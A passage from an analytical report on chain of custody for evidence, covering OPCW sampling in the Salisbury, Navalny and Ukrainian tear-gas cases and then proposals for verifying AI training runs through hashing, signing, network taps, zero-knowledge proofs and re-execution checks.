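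Custody was much better at Salisbury than at Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's record for the blood started with the patients, and the portions of British samples let the OPCW check the British laboratory's work. However, the team reached the contaminated sites more than two weeks after the attack, and Britain had controlled the sites until then, so the environmental samples alone could not refute a claim that the agent had been planted. The blood was better evidence because it showed that the patients had been exposed to the agent.

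Britain also told the team which chemical it had identified, which probably helped the team plan its work but meant that it was not working blind. Coding the samples could still protect the result, provided nobody told the designated laboratories the name of the chemical.

The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification. They found almost no impurities, so the team concluded that the agent was very pure. The published summary did not identify who had made or used it.

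Üzümcü said four designated laboratories had analysed the samples. Perhaps two tested the blood and the other two tested the environmental samples, since he referred to "the two designated labs" when discussing the control sample.

A second poisoning showed how a sample's unknown history can limit what chemists learn from it. On 30 June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley were exposed to the same agent in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died on 8 July, according to McLeish's *The Skripal case*. The agent was in a small bottle at Rowley's house. The OPCW (2018) could not tell whether the agent in the bottle came from the same batch as the agent in Salisbury. Nobody knew how the bottle had been stored, and moisture had affected the Salisbury samples, so a difference in impurities might have arisen after production.

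### The claim that Spiez had found BZ

On 14 April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory in Spiez. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said the laboratory had found BZ, which temporarily incapacitates people, and a precursor (a chemical used to make it) in the Salisbury samples. Lavrov said that NATO countries had possessed BZ and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. RFE/RL reported that he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March.

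Lavrov's quotation from that report also mentioned A-234, a Novichok agent, so even by his account the laboratory had found both the nerve agent and a second chemical.

Üzümcü replied on 18 April that the precursor, known as 3Q, had been in a control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory. Both designated laboratories had correctly reported it. He said the precursor had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW Team in Salisbury".

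The misunderstanding is easy to reproduce, since the laboratories receive unmarked containers. The codes in this example are invented:

| Container | What the laboratory reports | What the OPCW's key shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nerve agent | Sample from the scene |
| B | 3Q | Control |
| C | No relevant chemical | Blank |

A laboratory that reports both chemicals has passed the check. But someone who sees only the middle column could think all three containers came from Salisbury and announce that investigators had found 3Q there.

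Russia rejected the explanation. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said it did not fit the data Russia had obtained by analysing the OPCW's report (The Moscow Times, 2018).

The OPCW's explanation is still much more likely. The OPCW had sent controls of this kind to laboratories in its 2003 exercise, long before the dispute. BZ also works differently from a nerve agent, so a trace of it at the scene would not explain the evidence of nerve-agent exposure in the patients' blood.

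Lavrov said the laboratory had found both BZ and its precursor, 3Q, but Üzümcü said the laboratories had identified no chemical besides the nerve agent and 3Q. BZ also breaks down into 3Q, so a reader might infer BZ from 3Q, but that would not explain a report that named BZ. The laboratory's report would settle the question, but the OPCW keeps such reports confidential.

Confidentiality also prevented Spiez from defending itself. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes Spiez's spokesman, Andreas Bucher, as saying that the OPCW had refused Russia's request to name the laboratories. He said the laboratory's contract with the OPCW therefore barred him from confirming or denying Lavrov's claim.

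### Whether to publish the controls

Publishing the contents of a control before the analysis would make it useless, because the laboratory would know what to look for and which container held the control. Publishing them afterwards seems mostly beneficial. The OPCW could release the codes, the contents of each container and the date of preparation without naming the laboratories. It would have to vary its controls so that laboratories could not learn to recognise them, but it should do that anyway.

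A sceptic could still say that the OPCW had invented the control after seeing an embarrassing result. To guard against this charge, the OPCW could deposit a sealed description of the control with a neutral party before sending out the samples. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the description in advance, then release the description once the laboratories had reported, so that anyone could check it against the hash. The OPCW could then use the control as a cover story only if it had known beforehand which chemical the laboratories would find.

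Whoever computes the hash would first need to add a long random number to the description. Otherwise, a laboratory could discover the description by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. If there were 6,000 plausible chemicals and 1,000 possible concentrations of each, there would be only six million descriptions, and a computer could try them all in seconds.

### Navalny's samples from Berlin, 2020

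Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him for two days before he was flown to a hospital in Berlin. A German military laboratory found a Novichok nerve agent, and Germany asked the OPCW for help.

On 6 September hospital staff in Berlin took blood and urine from Navalny while an OPCW team watched. The designated laboratories found traces of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a type of poison that includes nerve agents. Its structure resembled that of the Novichok agents on the convention's lists, but it was not listed itself, so a search limited to listed chemicals could have missed it.

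Russia said its doctors had found no such poison, and filed legal assistance requests for Germany's data and material. Germany replied that Russia already had samples from Navalny's treatment in Omsk. In January 2021 it sent records of interviews with Navalny, which Russia considered inadequate. Russia also asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia, but the two sides did not agree on terms and no visit took place.

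Germany's answer was partly fair, because samples from Omsk would have been taken closer to the time of the poisoning and so gave Russia good material for its own investigation. But testing them could not show whether the laboratories had analysed the Berlin samples correctly. Navalny also had good reason to refuse to let Russia have any of his blood, since he accused the Russian state of trying to kill him. With his consent, an independent laboratory could have tested another portion, and both governments could have received the data.

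### The samples smuggled out after his death

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine in samples from him. According to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), this toxin comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The five governments concluded that poisoning was highly likely to have caused his death. According to Michigan Public (2026), they said Russia had "the means, motive and opportunity" and were reporting it to the OPCW.

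Little is publicly known about the samples' custody. Meduza's *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin* (2026) cites a report by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that someone smuggled the samples abroad and that several laboratories independently reached the same result. The governments appear not to have said who took the samples, when, or how they were kept. The governments may have good reason, since naming the people involved could endanger them.

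Agreement between laboratories is strong evidence that the samples contained epibatidine, but it does not rule out that someone added the toxin before testing. Epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia, so Navalny is very unlikely to have been exposed to it by accident. This does not identify the poisoner, because chemists can make the toxin in a laboratory.

Two further tests could partly make up for the lack of custody. DNA testing could confirm that the samples came from Navalny, as it confirmed the identity of some victims at Khan Shaykhun. Chemists could also look for products that the body forms when it processes epibatidine. Finding them would suggest that he was alive when the poison entered his body, because adding the toxin to a sample would not produce them.

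Russia said Navalny had died of natural causes. Its officials called the finding that he was killed "necro-propaganda", according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). Russia had Navalny's body first, so it was well placed to keep its own samples and offer them for independent testing.

### Grenades from Ukrainian trenches

Ukraine's requests concern CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it for riot control, but the convention bans its use as a method of warfare, partly because it can drive soldiers out of shelter and into enemy fire.

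The OPCW completed three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. They cover seven grenades from five incidents near the villages of Illinka and Mariivka, on the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. In each case investigators from Ukraine's security service collected the samples and later handed them to the OPCW. The investigators also took soil or vegetation from 5 to 20 metres away for comparison.

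| Incident | Days until collection | Results from the grenades | Comparison samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024, Illinka | 2 | CS in one grenade | Trace of CS in soil, reported by one laboratory |
| 2 October 2024, Mariivka | 2 | CS in one grenade | Nothing relevant in vegetation |
| 12 October 2024, Illinka | 7 | CS in one grenade | Nothing relevant in soil |
| 14 October 2024, Illinka | 5 | CS in two grenades | Same soil sample as for 12 October |
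| 28 February 2025, Mariivka | 1 | CS in one grenade; mainly breakdown products in a burned one | Trace of CS in soil, reported by one laboratory; nothing relevant in vegetation |

The traces in the comparison soil do not cast doubt on the evidence from the grenades, because the grenades themselves contained the chemical. The gas could have drifted there or been left by an earlier attack, or someone could have spread it while handling the samples. The OPCW (2024) records that people packing the first samples felt a burning sensation on their faces, though a witness thought this might have been sweat.

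In these reports, the OPCW treated weak findings less strictly than under the usual rule that two laboratories must agree. Its June 2025 conclusions state that the comparison soil and the frame of a drone contained CS, although only one laboratory had found it in each. The drone had burned beside the grenades, so even a confirmed trace would not show that it had carried them. The OPCW also had to correct the second report, explaining in March that one laboratory had found CS itself in a soil sample, not the breakdown product the report had named (OPCW, 2025). The correction did not affect the findings on the grenades.

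### Checking custody before the handover

The OPCW's teams had to judge whether the samples came from the places Ukraine named. They checked the Ukrainian seals, put each sample in a second sealed package and sent it to the OPCW's laboratory. They also studied custody records, messages on soldiers' phones and videos of the sampling, and interviewed witnesses with only an interpreter present. Ukraine supplied hashes for the files on its memory cards, so the OPCW could detect any later changes.

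The second report, from the OPCW (2025), shows that these checks could find problems:

- One type of camera had recorded the wrong date and time because changing its battery reset the clock. Other cameras had filmed the same work, so the team could compare the recordings.
- A soldier's photograph of the grenade from 2 October had lost its original metadata, the information that a phone stores about when and where it took a picture. The filename contained the right date, but the team said it could not confirm that date with certainty.
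- Soldiers had moved three grenades during heavy shelling, against their instructions. The team compared earlier photographs with videos of the collection and concluded that they were the same grenades.

These admissions make the custody assessment more believable. The first report said that metadata could identify a file's time and place "with certainty", a phrase the later reports dropped. That claim was too strong, because people can edit metadata and clocks can be wrong.

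The OPCW concluded that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody for all 19 samples. In its *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), Fernando Arias said that custody of the first samples was "fully guaranteed". Both claims go too far, because the OPCW could vouch for the samples only after it received them. For the earlier period it relied on Ukrainian records and witnesses, however consistent they were.

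Even perfect records would cover only the time after the investigators arrived. By then, the first grenade had been lying for two days in a trench held by Ukrainian soldiers. If a soldier had set off a captured Russian grenade there, the seals, videos and laboratory results could all have looked the same. The reports contain no evidence that anyone did this, but chemical analysis cannot rule it out.

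In the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), a witness said he had intercepted pictures from the camera of an approaching drone on 28 February. In them he recognised power lines across the river from his position. A recording of the pictures would have been much stronger evidence than his memory.

### Who dropped the grenades

The OPCW did not say who was responsible. Arias told member states in November 2024 that his staff's only task had been to identify the grenade's content and nature. Nobody had yet asked them to establish the full facts or help identify the perpetrators. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* confirms that the second report did not assign responsibility either.

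Ukraine then investigated the incident of 20 September 2024 itself, with technical support from the OPCW (Ukraine, 2026), and published its findings in November. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the grenade. The OPCW found that their handling of samples and digital evidence was consistent with its own standards, but it made no finding of its own about who was responsible.

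Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a grenade being dropped on Ukrainian troops. The video addresses the question that the chemical samples could not, but it also needs a custody record. Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel.

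The channel's disappearance makes the post harder to check, but does not show that it was fake. A dated copy held by an independent archive would help, especially if it predated Ukraine's public accusation. Investigators could also compare the trench, the grenade's position and the stain beside it with the videos of the sampling. A forger without access to the site would have had trouble getting all these details right.

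On 25 November the European Union and 34 governments demanded that Russia end its use of tear gas on the battlefield, as Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reported. Ukrainian prosecutors had named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect six days earlier, but no court has tested the evidence. Ukraine says there have been about 14,000 incidents of tear gas use. The OPCW's samples cover five of them, or about one in 2,800, so they provide little support for the total.

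### Russia's objections and a portion for the accused

After the third report, Russia's mission to the OPCW raised two main objections, according to *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*, an article by the Russian state news agency TASS. The mission said technical assistance covers the assessment of chemicals but not interviews and other investigative work. It also complained that the OPCW had ignored Russia's allegations against Ukraine. TASS itself stressed that Ukraine had supplied all the samples.

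The objection to investigative work is weak, because a laboratory result means little if nobody checks where the sample came from. Russia's complaint about equal treatment may be fair, but it has no bearing on what the grenades contained. Ukraine's role in collecting the samples is a more serious weakness, although inspectors could hardly have reached a trench under shellfire within two days.

A portion of the samples would have been of limited use to Russia in the Ukraine case. The OPCW's laboratory had mixed the first soil samples and divided them equally, so sharing them would have been technically possible. But Russia could have used its portion only to check whether the laboratories were right about CS, and the main dispute was about how the grenades had got there.

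Giving Russia a portion of the Salisbury samples would have let it test directly for BZ. Russia might have reported finding BZ whether or not it was there, so the OPCW would also have needed to keep a sealed portion for a laboratory that both sides accepted. This arrangement would protect an honest accused state as well as expose a dishonest one. If a sample contained a nerve agent, the OPCW could offer to analyze it in front of the accused state's chemists instead of handing it over.

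Russia may soon have a practical interest in who receives the samples. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027. If Russia supplies samples under the same rules, Ukraine, as the accused state, will not receive a portion of them.

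## Recording AI training runs and model weights as evidence

The OPCW can divide a sample into only so many portions, and two portions of the same soil may differ. Digital files avoid both problems because anyone can make unlimited exact copies. This would help inspectors check compliance if governments agreed to limit AI development. But a developer can write a false log in minutes, and inspectors may be unable to tell from the file alone that it is false.

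Existing rules rely on developers' own reports. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training used more than about 10²⁵ calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators have no technical way to check the calculation totals that developers declare.

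### What inspectors would collect

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it responds. A *training run* is the computation that sets those numbers, in which many chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the weights a little at each step. Inspectors could want four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Weights, including copies saved during training | Which model the developer trained or is using |
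| Training logs and settings | How the developer trained the model and how much computing it used |
| Data records | Whether the training data included particular material |
| Chip or network activity | What the hardware was doing, and when |

Developers would have good reason to refuse to hand over most of this evidence. A chemical sample may give a competitor clues about a company's process, but a copy of the weights would give it the whole product. The main proposals therefore leave the files with the developer and give inspectors only hashes of the files, which would reveal any later change.

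### How to protect a file

The procedure starts as it does in the IAEA's cameras, then adds an outside record:

1. The developer hashes the file and signs the hash with its private key.
2. It sends the signed hash to an outside party, which notes when it arrived.
3. The outside party adds it to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but is built to reveal any change to old ones.

The outside party should supply the timestamp, because a developer can set its own clock to any date. Even then, the timestamp shows only that the file existed by that date, not when the developer wrote it.

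#### Checking one entry in a hash tree

Most such logs use a hash tree, which lets an inspector check one entry without seeing the others. Suppose a developer has four daily training logs, A, B, C and D:

1. It hashes each log to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It joins *a* and *b* and hashes the result to get *ab*, then does the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*.
3. It joins *ab* and *cd* and hashes them to get a single value, the root, which it publishes.

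An inspector later asks for log C. The developer hands over C and the hashes *d* and *ab*. The inspector hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines that with *ab* to get the root. If the result matches the published root, C is the log that the developer recorded. Changing one character of C would have changed *c*, *cd* and the root.

The inspector has learned nothing useful about A, B or D, provided the developer added a random number to each log before hashing it. The method scales well because each extra hash in the check doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so checking one entry out of a million takes 20 hashes.

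If the developer adds four more logs, it can hash the old root together with the root of the new four. Anyone who saved the old root can then confirm that the larger tree still contains the original entries. This check works only if somebody saved the old root. A log's operator could also show different versions to different people, so those people need to compare their roots.

#### How long a signature lasts

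The disputes over Iran's and Syria's uranium show that evidence may have to last for decades, but a digital signature may not stay secure that long. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography used on the internet. The flaws do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards. The companies did not name the vulnerable methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell which existing signatures are at risk.

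If someone learned to forge an old type of signature, a record forged in 2036 could look the same as a genuine one from 2026. Archives can prepare by re-signing old records under a newer standard while the original signatures are still reliable. Keeping copies of the old hash-tree roots outside the archive would also help, because a forger who can fake a signature still can't add a file to an old tree without changing the root, unless the hash function fails too.

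### Model signing today

Companies already use these tools to protect the models they publish. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software, to AI models in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025). The publisher proves its identity by logging in to an account, such as a Google or Microsoft account. It creates a temporary pair of keys and receives a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. It then signs the model's hash and submits the signed hash to a public log, which returns the neighbouring hashes needed to check the entry. After that, the publisher no longer needs the private key, so it has no long-lived key to protect from theft.

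Hashing is the slowest step. The largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was about 2,300 gigabytes and took 32 minutes to hash on a powerful machine. Signing and logging it took less than a second more.

A model usually consists of many files, so the publisher signs a list of their hashes, as the industry group CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But publishers on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, had used an earlier, voluntary signing option for fewer than 2% of models, according to research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has worked with another site, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when publishers upload them.

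Automatic signing is convenient, but it starts the custody record only when the model is uploaded. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says the software's guarantee assumes that the training system is trustworthy.

Model signing is designed to protect users from someone who tampers with a developer's model, but under an AI agreement the developer itself would be the suspect. CoSAI treats a signed statement about a model as a claim by whoever signed it, and advises users to trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. The threat of losing trust may work well enough in a market where publishers need repeat customers, but it is much weaker against a government that needs to deceive inspectors only once.

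Mismatched hashes also reveal little about how different two models are. If a developer changes one weight out of 400 billion, the hash will be completely different even though the model behaves the same. To find out whether a model is a lightly altered copy of a banned one, inspectors would have to compare the two models' weights or behaviour.

### An unchanged record can still be false

A hash proves that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file was accurate at that point. If a developer invents a training log and then hashes, signs and timestamps it, the log will pass every check in the custody record.

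Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to a list of their training data, so that they can later prove whether a particular item was on it without revealing the rest. This could help in a copyright dispute, but here too the record could be inaccurate, since a developer could leave an item off the list and still train on it.

Dust is harder to fake than a training log because a physical process leaves traces that nobody chose to record. Someone planting uranium, for example, needs material with the right isotopes. A training log has no such traces, but the model's weights are a partial substitute because they result from a long computation on particular data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) thought it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to construct a different training history that led to exactly the same weights. If so, inspectors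 could test a log by re-running part of the recorded computation and checking whether it gives the recorded result.

The weights and the log may still not come from the run that the chips actually performed. To check that they do, each of the main proposals adds a source of evidence that the developer does not fully control.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit proposed that AI chips have built-in software that would pause a chip's work at random moments, copy the part of the weights in its memory and save a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The developer would also keep a training transcript with the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips, check them for tampering, read the saved hashes and ask the developer for the transcript that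 explained each one.

An average of one snapshot every ten days would be enough for most purposes. At that rate, a chip has about a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days.

Inspectors would have to trust the chip's software, and trust the chipmaker to approve only versions that take the snapshots. They would also need a complete register of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Shavit estimated that finding any run of 10²⁵ calculations in the world within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. Shavit assumed there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as a leading chip of 2023. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The number of checks would rise in proportion to the number of chips.

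Other drawbacks include the storage needed for transcripts and the delay from pausing chips, since one paused chip can hold up all the others in a run. The proposal was a high-level design with several unsolved problems. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking transcripts, even though the task was easier. Many chips in use lacked the necessary security features. Some also did other work, such as climate modelling, that the software could not reliably distinguish from training.

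The main proposals from 2026 are meant to avoid the wait for chips made for verification, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate would take six to ten years to design, certify and install.

### Taps on data-centre cables

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes adding monitors to existing data centres. The design treats the developer and the inspectors as rival states, each trying to cheat or spy without getting caught. It would work as follows:

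1. Inspectors install taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside.
2. The taps hash all the traffic and send out only the hashes, over a fibre that both sides can read. The developer recomputes them to confirm that the taps are not leaking anything else.
3. The developer keeps the original traffic or a way to reproduce it.
4. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre.
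5. At least three systems from different suppliers check the traffic, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. They release only an answer on which they agree.

A developer that cannot produce the matching traffic fails the check, so withholding records, as Iran did with camera recordings, would count against the developer. Inspectors still could not recover the missing records.

The two sides would need to trust optical parts that they can inspect under a microscope, and the guards and cameras that stop anyone rerouting a cable. They would not have to trust each other's chips. Cankaya considers this essential, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have also tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust,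 and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

The weakest assumption is probably that all communication passes through the taps. A developer might smuggle data past them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya suggests jamming and filtering these routes, and thinks limiting leaks to less than a few kilobits per second is more realistic than stopping them completely.

The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Cankaya wants a system that could be installed within weeks or months, mostly from parts already on sale. The proposal is still a working draft, and some important components do not exist yet, including a fixed-circuit device to strip hidden signals from network traffic. Training would also be harder to monitor than everyday use of a model, because the chips exchange far more data. Inspectors would have to place monitoring equipment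 around a whole training cluster or tap much faster links.

A failed check would also be ambiguous, because it might mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but a cheater could escape detection if they excused every failure as a fault. Cankaya says the two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate failures, but does not specify a procedure.

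### Proving a training step without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use such proofs to show that a developer followed its declared training procedure, without giving inspectors the weights, the data or the model's design.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. Inspectors then choose random items from the dataset, and the developer must run one training step on them and prove that it did so correctly. The developer can't prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know which items they will choose. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. When inspectors challenge a step, the developer repeats it and proves that the results match both the declared procedure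 and the recorded hashes.

Each proof can also include a running total of the calculations. If the developer has promised to stay below a limit, it cannot produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total over that limit. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on computing without learning how the model works.

The mathematics alone cannot show that the recorded run took place, because, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could produce a consistent set of hashes for an imaginary run. Their design therefore also needs a device that monitors network traffic. The stronger option is a tap that belongs to the inspectors. A network card that signs its own reports is weaker but easier to install, and it requires trust in its manufacturer. Both 2026 proposals thus depend on network monitoring.

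The estimated cost to the developer is 2% to 10% of the training budget, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the computation exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Fixing the order slows the computation. The estimate may be too low for a large run, because the measured slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% came from a fairly small model on eight chips. One part of the computation slows by 23% to 82%, and that slowdown grows with the length of the text.

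Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward half of training, which works out how to adjust the weights, for a full language model using the arithmetic that chips use. If that were impossible, the method would need a redesign.

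The design also does not cover several common practices, including reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights at a time. These omissions are serious because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves say that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models are increasingly important to the most capable systems.

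| | Chip snapshots (2023) | Network taps (2026) | Zero-knowledge proofs (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets hashed | Weights in memory at random moments | Traffic in and out of servers | Procedure, data, weights, intermediate results and network traffic |
| What inspectors must trust | Chip software, chipmaker and ownership register | Their own computers, optical parts and physical guarding | Mathematics, checking program and network witness |
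| Cost | Pauses, storage and chip inspections | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Estimated 2–10% of training cost |
| Readiness | Outline with unsolved problems | Working draft with some parts still to build | Proof of concept estimated for 2029 |
| Main objection | Needs secure chips and a complete register | Data may bypass the taps | Nobody has proved a full training step this way |

The taps look like the most practical place to start, because they need neither new chips nor a mathematical breakthrough. A developer worried about secrets would find the proofs more attractive, and Cankaya suggests the proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers.

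### Checking 300 segments

Inspectors could not afford to check a whole training run, but they don't have to. Suppose a developer divides its record into segments, such as short stretches of training, and 1% of them are false. If inspectors choose segments at random and always recognise a false one, the chance of finding at least one is:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share that is false)^(number checked)*

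If 1% of the record's segments are false, the chance that 300 checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the record has 100,000 segments or 100 million, but it depends heavily on how much of the record is false. If only 0.1% is false, 300 checks find a false segment just 26% of the time, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

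The developer has to commit to all the segments before it learns which ones inspectors will check. Otherwise it could correct those and leave the rest false. The test also has to be accurate. If it misses half of the false segments, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If it wrongly rejects one honest segment in 1,000, an honest developer has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks.

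This last figure matters because large training runs contain errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected hardware errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. Inspectors would probably have to repeat a failed check and look for a pattern before accusing anyone.

### Activity that nobody recorded

The sampling calculation covers only the segments in the record. If a developer honestly records a permitted run in one building and performs a banned run in another, none of the recorded segments is false, and even checking all of them would not reveal the banned run.

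Inspectors would have to compare the computing on record with what the hardware could have supplied. For example, if a site had 10,000 chips, they could supply 300,000 chip-days of computing in 30 days. If the records accounted for only 240,000, the other 60,000 may have been idle time or a hidden run. As with Iran's uncounted centrifuge parts, inspectors would need independent evidence to explain the gap.

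One way to check a machine for a hidden model is to fill its spare memory with random data and then request pieces of that data at unpredictable moments. If the machine answers quickly and correctly, it has little room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives hours. The operator would have to interrupt normal work, so inspectors could probably do this only occasionally.

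None of these checks would find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find one, they would need the register of chips that Shavit proposed, or signs such as unusual power use. The register would miss chips sold before it began. Shavit accepted that, because of these older chips and ordinary consumer hardware, inspectors could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

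## Testing AI evidence in independent laboratories

The counterpart of laboratory analysis for a training record is *re-execution*, which means re-running the segments of the recorded computation that inspectors have chosen to check. Researchers have made this work for training very small models and for adjusting medium-sized ones. Deciding whose computers should do the re-running is harder, because no developer wants its model weights to leave its premises.

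### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can't simply repeat a whole run and compare the final weights. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, explain that two honest runs of the same procedure end with different, equally valid weights if they start from different random ones. A short stretch from a recorded starting point is much more repeatable. Their check has four steps:

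1. The developer hands over the saved state at the start of a segment, the list of data used in it, and the weights at its end.
2. The inspectors check these files against the hashes that the developer recorded during training.
3. They load the starting state and run the same steps on the same data.
4. They compare their final weights with the recorded ones.

The saved state has to include more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds the running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights, the program's position in the training schedule and the dataset, and the state of its random-number generator. If any of these is missing, an honestly reported segment of training may fail the check, even if the weights file is perfectly preserved.

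A segment that passes shows only that its end follows from its start. If a developer tampers with one step and computes every later step correctly, the later segments will pass, so inspectors will catch the tampering only if they test the segment where it happened. They also have to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the finished model. Otherwise, a developer could record one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to a future version.

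### Rounding and tolerances

Two computers can get different results from the same calculation, even if no one has tampered with them, because they round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add many numbers, and the order can vary.

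The possible rounding error depends on how the machine groups the additions. According to the standard limits cited in *DTX* (2026), a design for a training chip, adding 1,024 numbers one after another can produce about 100 times as much rounding error as adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on.

Inspectors can either reproduce the original order exactly or accept small differences. Xia and colleagues took the exact approach with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their system changes only a small set of added weights, so the result is weaker evidence about training a large model from scratch.

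Different chips may still produce an exact match. Cankaya argues that a different machine can imitate the original order if the developer records the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has shown this for the responses of a model with 4 billion weights, though with software not yet optimized for speed. If it also works for training, laboratories could use computers from different suppliers and still expect identical results.

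The alternative is a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the disagreement relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

*error = distance between re-run and recorded end weights ÷ distance the re-run moved from the start*

An error of 0 is a perfect match. If the developer skipped the segment and recorded the starting weights again as the end weights, the error is 1. To set the tolerance, the inspector trains a model under the same procedure, re-runs segments of that training, and multiplies the largest error by ten. If the largest error is 0.005, for example, the tolerance is 0.05.

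For one type of model, an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The upper end is very loose. In one falsified run, the developer had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits and measured errors. If two parties disagree, they narrow the dispute down to a single operation and check it. Checking one operation against its own tolerance probably leaves a cheat less room than applying one tolerance to a whole segment. The inspector and the developer should agree on the tolerances before training starts, because a hostile inspector could otherwise set them so tightly that an honest developer fails.

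### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues checked 405 honest and 1,215 falsified runs of three types of small model by re-running ten segments of each run. They caught every run in which the developer had tampered with the training steps or corrupted the data throughout. Depending on the model, they missed 31% to 47% of runs that were 10% invented and 2% to 4% of those that were 30% invented. They caught every run that was 50% invented.

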